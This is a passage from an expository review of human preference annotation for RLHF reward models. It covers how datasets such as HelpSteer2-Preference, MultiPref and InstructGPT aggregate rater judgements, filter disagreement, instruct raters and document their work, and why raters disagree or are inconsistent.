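| −2, 1, 2 | 67% | −2, 1, 2 | 4 | Dropped |
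| −3, −3, 1, 2, 3 | 60% | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | Label 2, used in training |

The last row gets the same label as the first, although two of its five raters thought Response 1 was much better and the mean of all five scores is 0. Two comparisons with a larger majority for Response 2 are excluded from training.

For comparisons with three usable scores, the averaging rule works as a consensus filter, because the reward model trains on a comparison only if all three raters chose the same response. When raters disagree about which response is better, their scores fall on both sides of zero. Since nobody can answer 0, those scores span at least 3 points unless they are all −1 or 1. The rule drops comparisons with a gap that large, and if the scores are all −1 or 1, their mean rounds to 0, which also excludes the comparison. When all three raters choose the same response, their scores are at most two points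 apart and their mean can't round to 0, so the comparison is kept.

A comparison with four usable scores is kept only if at least three raters choose the same response. With five usable scores, at least three raters always choose the same response, so the limit on the gap can't remove the comparison. If the number of raters varies, the rule is stricter for comparisons with fewer of them.

The label 0 can also mislead. It means that some raters slightly preferred one response and some slightly preferred the other, because raters had no option to rate the two as equal. If two responses really were equal and three raters each chose −1 or 1 at random, all three would agree a quarter of the time, and the comparison would go into training with a label for a difference that doesn't exist.

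HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same scale and the same way of combining scores, with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues released the comparisons with label 0 but didn't train their reward models on them. They also changed how they handle invalid responses, removing a comparison if even one rater answers that neither response is valid. This removes pairs with a serious problem that only one rater noticed, but each extra rater increases the chance of removing a comparison by mistake. If each rater had an independent 5% chance of giving that answer by mistake, a comparison with three raters would have a 14% chance of removal, and one with five raters a 23% chance.

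### What a disagreement filter removes

HelpSteer2-Preference removed 10% of its comparisons because they exceeded the limit on the gap. The team also removed the 22% of the remaining comparisons that were labelled 0, because it had little confidence in which response people preferred. That left 7,118 pairs.

Discarding comparisons on which raters disagree makes sense if the disagreement comes from some raters misreading the question, but it also changes the mix of comparisons in the dataset. Suppose a developer collects three judgements on each of 1,000 comparisons and keeps only the unanimous ones. In 500 comparisons, one response contains a factual error, and each rater has a 95% chance of choosing the other response. In the other 500, the responses differ only in length, and 60% of people prefer the shorter one.

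About 429 of the comparisons with a factual error survive, but only about 140 of the comparisons about length, so length comparisons fall from half of the dataset to a quarter. The surviving length labels favour the longer response 23% of the time. Single labels would have favoured it about 40% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it.

Differences in taste cause much of the disagreement in real data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 randomly chosen comparisons with conflicting judgements from each of two datasets and sorted them by cause. Raters often disagreed about how long a response should be, how it should be organized and which piece of writing they liked better. They also disagreed about refusals, including which of two ways of refusing was better. A filter that removes disputed comparisons would therefore leave a reward model with less evidence about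 when and how to refuse, a subject on which a developer may particularly want to know what people think.

The effect can also vary between languages or vendors. Scores in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference peak near 0, while those in the general, science and code parts peak near −2 and 2. Removing the zeros before training therefore probably takes out a larger share of the multilingual comparisons. If Translated's raters are more cautious, this removes comparisons because of how the raters answer rather than because the responses were harder to tell apart.

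Filtering also makes raters look more consistent than they were. In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, rose from 0.489 for the raw scores to 0.843 after the team kept the three closest scores and applied the limit on the gap. Part of that rise is automatic because the rule selects scores that are close together. The higher figure describes the filtered dataset, so it doesn't show how likely two new raters would be to agree.

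### What overlap costs

The cost of a label depends on the number of raters and the number of comparisons the rule discards. If three people each judge the same 100 comparisons for HelpSteer2-Preference, the developer pays for 300 judgements. The rule then removes 10 comparisons for wide gaps between judgements and about 20 more with a label of 0. That leaves about 70 comparisons, or about 4.3 judgements for each one kept. With five raters for every comparison and the same losses, it would be about 7.1 judgements.

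| Dataset | Raters per item | Judgements per usable label |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Three rankings per set of replies in the listed settings | 3 for a pair of replies, plus reviews of each reply |
| BeaverTails, larger release | 3.35 safety labels per question-answer pair on average | About 3.35 if a developer combines them, 1 if it uses each separately |
| HelpSteer2 | Three, or five after a wide disagreement; 3.41 on average | Between about 3.8 and 6 for each scored response |
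| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three to five | Between about 4.3 and 7.1 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five | More than 3 |

These figures come from published counts and rates, and some rest on simplifying assumptions. For HelpSteer2, 3.41 raters per response and a loss of 10% give 3.8 judgements per released score. But Wang and colleagues report that they and the vendor excluded about half of all judgements at some stage. If three judgements survived for each released response, the project must have collected about six. The higher figure is probably closer to the real amount of work, because it includes judgements from raters whom the vendor later removed.

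Ranking more replies at once can reduce the work per comparison. Three rankings of two replies give one comparison, while three rankings of four replies give six, or one for every half a ranking, although ordering four replies is more work than choosing between two. OpenAssistant also uses reviews. With three reviews per reply, a pair of replies takes six reviews and three rankings to produce one comparison, plus the time volunteers spent writing the replies.

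Prices are harder to find than counts. Ji and colleagues estimate that BeaverTails raters earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour, compared with a minimum wage of $3.55 in Beijing. If we assume a safety label took two minutes, one label would cost $0.23 to $0.30 in wages, and 3.35 labels per answer would cost $0.78 to $1.02. The vendor's fee would be higher because it also covers recruitment, training and the staff who review each batch.

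OpenAssistant rewarded its volunteers with points and places on a leaderboard. According to the papers on the NVIDIA datasets, Scale AI sets pay by project, required skills and local living costs, and Translated's raters earn at least their local minimum wage. The papers give no amounts. Specialist raters are likely to cost more, which would make each extra judgement more expensive. HelpSteer3-Preference required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions and experience as a software engineer for code.

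At about 4.3 judgements each, a budget of 50,000 judgements would buy about 11,700 labels of the kind that HelpSteer2-Preference used for training.

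## What raters are told and what developers publish about it

A label's meaning depends on what the developer asked as well as how many people answered. Raters told to put helpfulness first may choose a response they would reject if told to put safety first. Anyone who uses the data later needs to know what instructions the raters had and how the developer turned their judgements into labels, but developers often leave out some of this information.

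### Instructions in four projects

OpenAI's contractors judged InstructGPT's responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They had to infer what the user wanted, including things the user hadn't spelled out, such as a true answer. The three criteria can conflict, and OpenAI changed their order of priority during the project. While collecting training data, including the labels for the reward model, it put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, it told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those. The researchers hadn't done this in training because it would have required some difficult design decisions, which they left to future work.

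As an exception, the evaluation instructions let contractors favour a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it was about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice.

Contractors also answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it gave harmful advice or contained violent content. In an early version, they judged whether a response was potentially harmful. The team dropped that question because contractors had to speculate about how someone would use the text, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the response would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. The BeaverTails team later made a similar change by splitting safety into 14 questions.

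Anthropic left much more to the rater in 2022. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the team as saying that, for "helpful" and "harmless", they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They wanted to test training techniques, not to define those words. Two workers could therefore disagree about which reply was more helpful without either breaking a rule.

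For Llama 2, Meta collected helpfulness and safety comparisons separately and gave raters different guidelines for each. Raters could prefer a response with detailed bomb-making instructions when judging helpfulness and reject it when judging safety.

NVIDIA divided the task further for HelpSteer2, asking raters to score overall helpfulness and four other attributes. Correctness means that a response includes the relevant facts without errors, and coherence means that it is clear and consistent. Complexity is the depth of knowledge needed to write the response, and verbosity is the amount of detail relative to what the user asked for. A rater can therefore record that a response is long without calling it bad, but still has to decide how much unnecessary length should lower the helpfulness score.

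### One prompt with opposite labels

Suppose a café owner asks an AI system to write a one-star review of the café next door. In response A, the system writes a vivid review complaining about cold coffee and a rude waiter. In response B, it declines to invent a bad experience and offers to write a poster for the owner's café.

A rater who puts helpfulness to the user first will probably choose A, because it does what the user asked. One who puts truthfulness and harmlessness first will choose B, because A makes false claims that could make the neighbour lose customers. OpenAI's exception wouldn't apply to A, since an invented review is more than slightly untruthful.

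Extra raters wouldn't reveal the problem. Three careful raters with the first set of instructions would all choose A, and three with the second would all choose B, so each group would have an agreement rate of 100%. If the developer changed the instructions halfway through the project and pooled the labels, about half of the comparisons like this one would favour the fake review. The reward model would learn a margin near 0, just as it would if the public were evenly divided about fake reviews.

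Vague instructions can have a similar effect. Coyne calls this fragmentation and gives the example of OpenAI telling contractors to make outputs "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A contractor might think this meant applying company policy, following their own conscience or guessing what most people would think. OpenAI's ranking of the criteria narrows the choice but doesn't specify whose idea of harm to use. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree, but doesn't test this.

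### Three roles for a rater

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have, which the paper calls extension, evidence and authority:

- **Extension:** raters stand in for the designers and try to judge as the designers would if they had the time.
- **Evidence:** raters tell the designers something they don't know, either about a fact (is this dose of medicine correct?) or about a community's views (would people find this joke offensive?).
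- **Authority:** raters decide on behalf of the public, and the designers have a reason to follow the decision even if they disagree with it.

A developer can signal the rater's role by how it words the question. For the café prompt, "Which response best fits company policy?" suggests the extension role. "Would most people find this review acceptable?" asks for evidence about other people's views, and "Should the system be able to write reviews like this?" gives the rater a say in the decision.

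If raters are meant to judge as the designers would, a rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake. The developer can hire people who tend to agree with its staff, test them on questions the staff have already answered, and overrule them. One judgement per comparison may be enough if the raters usually agree with the designers. More votes help to catch slips, and taking the majority label is sensible because the disagreement is only noise. If the votes are split, a designer can decide.

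Majority labels can also serve as evidence about facts. Coyne appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about group decisions. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right 78% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 35% of the time. A developer who wants to check medical claims should therefore find raters who know medicine before paying for more votes.

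A developer who wants to learn a community's views needs to know how opinion is divided. Coyne considers majority labels inappropriate for this purpose and recommends using the percentage on each side, which becomes a soft label in training. Estimating that percentage accurately for a single comparison takes many raters. If 60% of people prefer A, three people chosen at random will all make the same choice 28% of the time, and three votes can never split 60 to 40.

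Not every comparison needs many raters. Single labels average out over many similar comparisons if the raters are representative and comparisons are assigned to them at random. Anthropic's early data would not meet that condition, because about 20 workers produced most of it. Agreement rates and test questions are also poor measures of quality here, since a careful rater with an unusual opinion could fail both.

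Whether raters have authority over a developer depends mostly on how the developer selects them. Coyne argues that being hired to compare responses does not give a lone rater this authority. A group can have some if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. These conditions fit a panel that judges each comparison together better than a single rater, although a developer might argue that the whole pool of raters is the panel.

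Majority rule is the usual choice for a panel, but Coyne doesn't think it settles the matter. People have more reason to accept losing a vote if they can expect to win others. Suppose 30% of the population belongs to a group that always votes differently from everyone else. Its members would hold a majority on only about one in ten randomly chosen panels of nine. The developer could give their votes more weight but would need a moral argument for doing so. Consensus filtering is also hard to justify under this role, because the developer would discard the panel's decision whenever the panel was divided.

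Coyne classifies OpenAI's three projects from 2019 to 2022 as extension and Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence, partly because Anthropic didn't choose workers for their agreement with its staff. The classification is open to doubt, since a team that mainly wants to test a training method might let workers define "helpful" for themselves because the exact definition makes little difference to the test.

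Some of the roles are incompatible. If a developer selects and corrects raters until they agree with its staff, they lose the independence that authority requires. Coyne also warns against presenting such labels as the verdict of the public, because the company would seem to have handed over some of its responsibility for the model's behaviour while still controlling it. Evidence and authority can go together, as in a jury. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because jurors tend to get the facts right and because they were chosen at random.

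Extension and evidence usually conflict, except when the designers themselves want the model to reflect an independent standard or the views of a community. They should then choose raters who are good at judging by that standard. This exception weakens one of Coyne's criticisms. OpenAI asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, and Coyne sees a minor inconsistency in this because the question treats applicants as a source of knowledge. But OpenAI may have wanted raters who would notice offensive content that its own researchers would miss.

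Coyne recommends collecting judgements about different qualities separately. The designers could set the model's tone according to their own taste, experts could check its facts, and a representative sample could judge what is offensive. A panel with authority could decide whether the model should take a position on a political controversy. This would cost more than a single pipeline. Someone would also have to decide how to weigh the qualities when they conflict, and Coyne notes that the same three roles could be used for that decision.

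### How often researchers document their raters' work

Outsiders cannot judge whether a developer's methods suit the role it gave its raters unless the developer publishes those methods. Two surveys from 2026 measured how often researchers report such details. Both cover language research broadly, not just preference data for reward models.

For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from major computational linguistics venues for 34 terms such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". They then used Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro to extract 26 kinds of information about each task people had performed. To check the model, they compared its answers with their own agreed answers for 72 other tasks. The two sets of answers matched 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other.

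*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers in which people evaluated long AI-generated text. Five researchers read the papers and checked each against 20 reporting criteria, giving credit for any information, even if it was inadequate.

| | Kunilovskaya and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,667 tasks from 1,603 papers, 2018–2025 | 284 papers, 2024–2025 |
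| Instructions for raters | 34% | About 50% |
| Number of raters | 65% (per item) | 77% (in total) |
| How the researchers handled disagreement | 24% | About 30% |

The gap on instructions probably comes largely from the different standards. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted instructions only if they were accessible and complete enough for someone else to repeat the task. The share of tasks that met this standard rose from 20% in 2018–2021 to 40% in 2022–2025. Over the same period, the share with a stated number of raters per item fell from 69% to 63%. The figures for raters per item are uncertain because the model matched the agreed answer on that question only 69% of the time. The human coders did no better, which suggests that many papers are unclear on this point.

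The tasks not counted in the 24% figure for handling disagreement include some with only one rater, where there was no disagreement to resolve, and some where the researchers just averaged the scores. Of the 2,667 tasks, 336 used a majority vote and only 14 kept the division of opinion as a soft label. Comparisons and rankings made up 353 tasks, or 13%, including some that researchers collected to evaluate finished systems.

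The median paper in the other survey met 7 of the 20 criteria, and none met all 20. Mei and colleagues expected that most studies could meet 15 or 16. Only 46% of the papers reported how much raters agreed.

Datasets for reward models may be better documented than these averages suggest, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that researchers building a dataset reported more than those evaluating a model. But the surveys cover published papers, and developers keep much of their preference data private. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Developers usually buy the data from a vendor and agree on detailed instructions with it, and the vendor's default contract often forbids them from publishing the results.

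### What a reader needs to reconstruct a label

If a dataset lists Response 2 as the winner of a comparison, a reader can't tell whether one person chose it or five did unless the developer states how many raters judged each pair. The reader also needs to know how the developer combined the judgements, since a vote and an average can produce different winners.

The rule for ties can matter just as much. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested several rules on MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons. For each comparison, Jha derived one label from the two experts and another from the two crowdworkers, then counted how often the two labels had opposite winners. The two experts gave different answers on half of the comparisons, so the tie rule often determined their label.

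Suppose one expert chooses A, the other chooses B, and both crowdworkers choose B. If a split counts as a tie, the experts' label doesn't contradict the crowdworkers'. If A wins whenever at least one of the two raters chose it, the experts' label is A, the opposite of the crowdworkers'. Across the dataset, the two groups' labels had opposite winners on 2.5% of comparisons under the first rule and 29.8% under the second, although the judgements were the same. Jha suspects that such differences also affect reward models, since they learn from individual labels, but did not train one to test this.

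A reader also needs to know which comparisons the developer discarded and why, because a filter can change the mix of subjects and opinions in the data. Publishing the discarded comparisons is more useful than publishing a count of them, since other researchers can then try a different filter.

Each judgement should carry a code that identifies the rater without revealing their name. If the code stays the same across comparisons, a reader can check whether a few people produced most of the data or whether someone nearly always picked the response on the left. Researchers can then train a reward model on some raters' judgements and test it on others'. Each judgement should also be labelled with the version of the instructions the rater had. In the café example, that label would show that the apparent split over fake reviews came from a change in the instructions.

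The projects in the two preceding sections disclose different parts of this information.

| Dataset | Overlap | How judgements become a label | Individual judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Five for 5% of queries; no figure for the rest | Repeated judgements count as separate labels | Kept separate in the label counts |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Usually one | The rater's preferred summary wins | Usually the same as the label |
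| InstructGPT, 2022 | Mostly one | One rater's ranking, split into pairs | OpenAI has not published the rankings |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | No figure | The rater's choice, without the weakest preferences | Unclear, because the overlap is unclear |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | Three in the listed settings | Ranked pairs | The released label is a merged rank |
| BeaverTails, 2023 | 3.35 safety labels per answer on average in the larger release | Left to the user for safety labels | Apparently released in 2023 for safety |
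| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Three to five | Three closest sets of scores, combined | Not in the release that Jha describes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024, and HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Three to five | Mean of the three closest scores, rounded | Combined labels released; individual scores not confirmed |
| MultiPref, 2024 | Four | Users can apply their own rule | Available, with experts and crowdworkers marked |

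Jha describes the HelpSteer2 dataset as combined scores with no rater identifiers, but individual judgements do exist, and *Diverging Preferences* analysed some of them in 2024. Developers can add files to a dataset after its first release, so a description of its contents should include a date.

Individual judgements are also of limited use for studying disagreement if only one person judged each item. Jha had hoped to include PRISM, another preference dataset from 2024, but each of its conversations had only one participant, so there was no second person's judgement to compare.

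## How often raters disagree, and why

When several people judge the same comparison, they often choose different responses. These disagreements are fairly easy to count but harder to explain, and what a developer should do with a split vote depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Who agreed with whom

Most published agreement rates for preference data lie between 65% and 80%, but they don't all compare the same groups of people. In OpenAI's summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. Raters also agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and this rose to 77% when three raters' judgements were combined. The two 72% figures are easy to confuse. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report the rise from 72% to 77% without mentioning the researchers.

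When both summaries in the same paper came from one small model, single raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the gap is too small to show that the researchers were less consistent than the raters they hired.

The InstructGPT figures measure how often raters agreed with each other. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported poor agreement between researchers and raters, which doesn't show how often two of Anthropic's raters would have agreed.

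Two later projects measured agreement on a wide range of instructions. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which tested openly available training data, had two raters judge each of 119 comparisons. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, has four judgements on each of 1,752 comparisons and measures how well each rater's choice matches those of the other three.

| Project | Who is compared | Agreement |
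|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | Rater with rater | 72% |
| The same project, comparisons with enough repeated labels | One rater with researchers | 72% |
| The same comparisons | Most common choice of three raters with researchers | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, raters who produced the training data | Rater with rater | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, raters who took no screening test | Rater with rater | 77.3% |
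| *How Far Can Camels Go?* | Rater with rater, with half credit if only one chose a tie | 72% |
| *HREF* | One rater with the other three | 67% |

Ties also affect these rates. When Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement between raters and researchers, they left out comparisons on which either was indifferent. This removed some of the closest comparisons and so probably raised the agreement rate.

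### Easy pairs and close calls

An average agreement rate depends heavily on which responses the developer pairs. In the summarization project, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient raters compared two summaries from the same trained policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient raters compared a model's summary with one written by a person. The researchers agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

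Gooding and Mansoor found two extreme cases in the same dataset, each with votes from 22 raters. The raters split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries. Both summaries included the question of whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip or go somewhere new, and one also included a question about the best route. On the other pair, all 22 chose the same summary, and the rejected summary included a sentence that barely made sense. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends largely on the gap in quality between the two texts.

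Raters can also split when each response is better in a different way. In one of the project's examples, a woman writes that she is nervous about shopping for a wedding dress and is having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covers both problems but adds that she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose the first and three the second. Their instructions gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy, but stated that there were no hard rules for trading off the two.

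Pairs that are close in quality may become more common as a policy improves. Two raters agreed about 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from a model before reinforcement learning, and about 60% of the time on pairs from a model of the same size after it. The second figure has a standard error of 6 points, so the real drop could be much smaller.

Agreement also varies by type of task, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across the 11 task categories in *HREF*. On MultiPref, Jha found that labels from experts and crowdworkers differed about as often when the two models were far apart in overall quality (51%) as when they were closely matched (48%). A developer therefore can't necessarily tell which comparisons are close from which models wrote the responses, since a strong model can still write a poor answer to a particular prompt.

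### Measuring divergence

*Diverging Preferences* studies disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in more detail. The researchers count a comparison as diverging if its raters disagree about which response is better and at least one rater has more than a slight preference. MultiPref's raters stated directly how strong their preferences were. For HelpSteer2, the researchers inferred this from the difference between a rater's helpfulness scores for the two responses, treating one point as a slight preference and two or more as a strong one.

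By this definition, preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so in both datasets agreement was better than chance but far from complete.

Suppose one rater thinks A is much better, two think A is slightly better and one thinks B is slightly better. This comparison counts as diverging because one rater has a strong preference. If two raters slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B, the comparison doesn't count, even though the vote is evenly split, because the definition excludes comparisons that nobody felt strongly about.

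A vote is more likely to split when there are more raters, so MultiPref's higher rate of disagreement doesn't show that its raters were more divided than HelpSteer2's. MultiPref had four raters per comparison and HelpSteer2 usually had three. If every rater independently had a 10% chance of choosing the less popular response, the vote would split on 27% of comparisons with three raters, 34% with four and 41% with five. HelpSteer2 had the higher rate under a stricter definition of disagreement, which counts only comparisons where raters had strong preferences on both sides. These made up 15% of comparisons in HelpSteer2 and 11% in MultiPref.

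### Ten causes of disagreement

From 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset, the researchers drew up a list of ten causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | A user asks the model to pretend to be a database server. One response describes the server, and the other imitates its command prompt. | 20% | 22% |
| Length | A user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53. | 38% | 44% |
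| Format | One response compares two styles of hot pot in a numbered list, and the other uses headings. | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in writing | Both responses give a recipe for refried beans in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | One explanation of Schrödinger's cat brings in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other stays more general. | 10% | 10% |
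| Safety | A user asks how to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea, and the other lists methods. | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A user types a garbled sum. One response says it can't be worked out, and the other suggests what the user might have meant. | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | A user wants ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses, and the other helps. | 5% | 4% |
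| Two ways of refusing | A user asks why Latinos are privileged. One response gently reframes the question, and the other corrects its assumption. | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A user asks how to find a generator of a mathematical group. One response describes a method for finding prime numbers. | 14% | 24% |

The percentages in each column add up to about 160% because disagreement over a single comparison can have several causes. For example, a long answer may also use more headings and go into more technical detail.

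Three of the researchers then coded 50 new comparisons from each dataset to see whether they would assign the same causes of disagreement. Two coders counted as agreeing only if they gave a comparison exactly the same set of causes. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is respectable for such a strict test, but the coders still often chose different causes.

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. They estimate that factors such as length, technical level and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. These factors are plausible causes, but responses also differ in length when raters agree, so showing that length causes disagreement would require comparing how often it differs when raters agree and when they disagree. The coding also can't show whether a rater who chose the short answer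 about necklaces would choose it again next week.

### Slips, unstable judgements and lasting differences

A rater might choose the long necklace answer for three reasons. The choice could be a slip, where the rater wanted the short answer but mixed up the two responses. The judgement could be unstable, if the rater likes detail on some days and brevity on others. Or the rater might always want detailed answers, which is a lasting difference from people who always want short ones.

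Suppose 80% of votes go to the short answer and 20% to the long one. Everyone might prefer the short answer but choose the long one by mistake 20% of the time. Everyone might instead have an unstable preference that favours the short answer 80% of the time. Or 80% of people might always want the short answer and 20% always want the long one. In all three cases, two randomly chosen raters would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and single labels on many similar comparisons would split 80 to 20.

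A developer can separate lasting differences from the other two causes by asking the same raters again. Raters with lasting preferences would always repeat their choice, while those who slip at random or change their minds would repeat it only 68% of the time if their two judgements are independent. To tell slips from unstable judgements, the developer could point out the detail a rater may have missed, because a rater who slipped would correct the choice, while one with an unstable preference might have nothing to correct.

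Real disagreement is probably a mixture. For a given comparison, let p be a rater's chance of choosing response A on any one occasion. Then

repeat rate − agreement rate = 2 × variance of p across raters

where the repeat rate is how often a rater makes the same choice twice, and the agreement rate is how often two different raters make the same choice. If p is the same for everyone, raters agree with each other as often as they agree with themselves. If the repeat rate is 68% and the agreement rate is 60%, two raters disagree 40% of the time. One rater's two judgements would already differ 32% of the time, so lasting differences account for the remaining 8 points, or a fifth of the disagreement.

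### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalized AI assistants, includes a small test of whether raters repeat their own judgements. Participants judged pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, the model had access to personal information about the participant for one response but not the other. Three days later, ten participants came back and judged some of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices.

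When raters judged 75 comparisons a second time, they preferred the same response as before in 51 of them, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use for testing their models.

If the 75 comparisons were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 79%, but it should be wider because they came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. Participants could say that the two responses were about the same, so some of the 24 changes may have been changes to a tie rather than reversals.

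Even so, the result is striking because these raters had asked the questions themselves and knew what they wanted. Some of the changes may have been sensible. For example, someone who wanted help with a decision on Monday may have made it by Thursday and need something different from the answer.

The repeat rate of 68% is no higher than the agreement between different raters in several of the projects above. If raters in those projects were equally inconsistent, slips and unstable judgements could explain nearly all of their disagreement. But the tasks were very different, and nobody else judged the participants' personal questions, so we don't know how often different raters would agree on the same comparisons. The figures for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 show how often different raters agree, but not how often the same rater would repeat a judgement.

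### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that unstable judgements may not cancel out when a developer combines them. Their main evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

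The remaining raters tended to see more harm. Raters who were more consistent than average gave scores about 13 points higher than the others. Removing the same number of raters at random would change some majority labels, because some votes are close, but it wouldn't be expected to push the scores in one direction.

The more consistent raters weren't necessarily right, because the researchers measured inconsistency by how far apart a rater's scores were for similar prompts. A rater who scores every prompt on a dangerous topic close to 100 will look very consistent, even without reading the prompts carefully. Filtering out inconsistent raters could therefore remove people who used more of the scale. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

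Other parts of the study give clearer evidence of unstable judgements. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they considered the same in meaning but worded differently. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

They also examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a participant had scored an identical response to an identical prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 25 of these cases, they judged that the rater seemed to have no real preference. For example, one person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 involved preferences the rater seemed to have formed on the spot. For example, a neutral answer about whether Kanye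 West is a good role model could seem either balanced or evasive, and one person scored it 87 and later 54. Four cases looked like mistakes, and one looked like a real opinion that was still forming.

The researchers chose these cases because the scores had changed, so the proportions don't show how common unstable judgements are. Direct comparisons may also be more stable than scores, since a rater sees both responses at once and doesn't have to remember what a 70 meant last time. Ziegler and colleagues switched from scores to comparisons partly because their raters' standards drifted.

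Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain why raters are inconsistent, since Ghafouri and colleagues report inconsistency even among raters who passed attention checks and judged clear-cut items reliably. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of it, so a developer couldn't avoid the inconsistency by recruiting a particular type of person.

Asking people twice also can't show whether they disagree because they read the instructions differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can answer consistently. Their disagreement would then look like a lasting difference, although clearer instructions might remove it.

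### Experts against crowdworkers

If groups of people have lasting differences in preference, members of the same group should tend to take the same side. Jha tested this on the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose different labels on 23.6% of these, including cases where one group chose a tie, and opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, a set of human judgements on chatbot answers, the benchmark's creators and outside experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 similar items.

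Jha regards the 9.2% disagreement rate as a minimum, because requiring both groups to be unanimous leaves mostly easy comparisons. But the two groups can also disagree by chance. Suppose experts and crowdworkers have identical preferences, and each rater independently has an 80% chance of choosing the same favoured response. Ignoring ties, the two pairs would name opposite winners in about 11% of the comparisons where both are unanimous. The 9.2% alone therefore doesn't show that experts want different things from crowdworkers. Regrouping the same four raters into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, would help test this. If the mixed pairs named opposite winners about as often, expertise would explain little of the disagreement.

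Jha's tests with AI judges suggest that crowdworkers and experts really do differ. Three language models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts'. The groups may have different tastes, or one may be less consistent. Jha first suspected random errors in the labels, but those should have made the gap larger for more consistent AI judges, and it was smaller.

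Whatever the difference is, it largely averaged out when Jha used the labels to rank models. Both groups ranked the six models in the same order, and no model's win rate changed by more than 2.8 percentage points. This stability is of little help to a developer training a reward model on the individual labels.

### Signal and noise in a split vote

*Diverging Preferences* makes a good case that when raters disagree, they are usually responding to real differences between the answers. The evidence that each rater's preferences are consistent is much weaker. A rater can have a reason to prefer the shorter of two answers and still choose the longer one next time.

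Raters may disagree partly because both answers are good enough. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, raters agreed 84% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, compared with 72% on which of two was better. This gap may be misleading, because raters can easily agree on acceptability by chance if most responses are acceptable.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, let raters accept as many responses as they liked. Twenty people in Malaysia judged responses to questions on local topics. Each question had three responses, and three people accepted or rejected each one. For 85 of 107 questions, at least two responses won majority approval. The researchers argue that choosing a single winner hides answers that are valid from different cultural or historical perspectives. Their example is Malaysia's independence, which one could date to 1957, when Malaya became independent,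 or to 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

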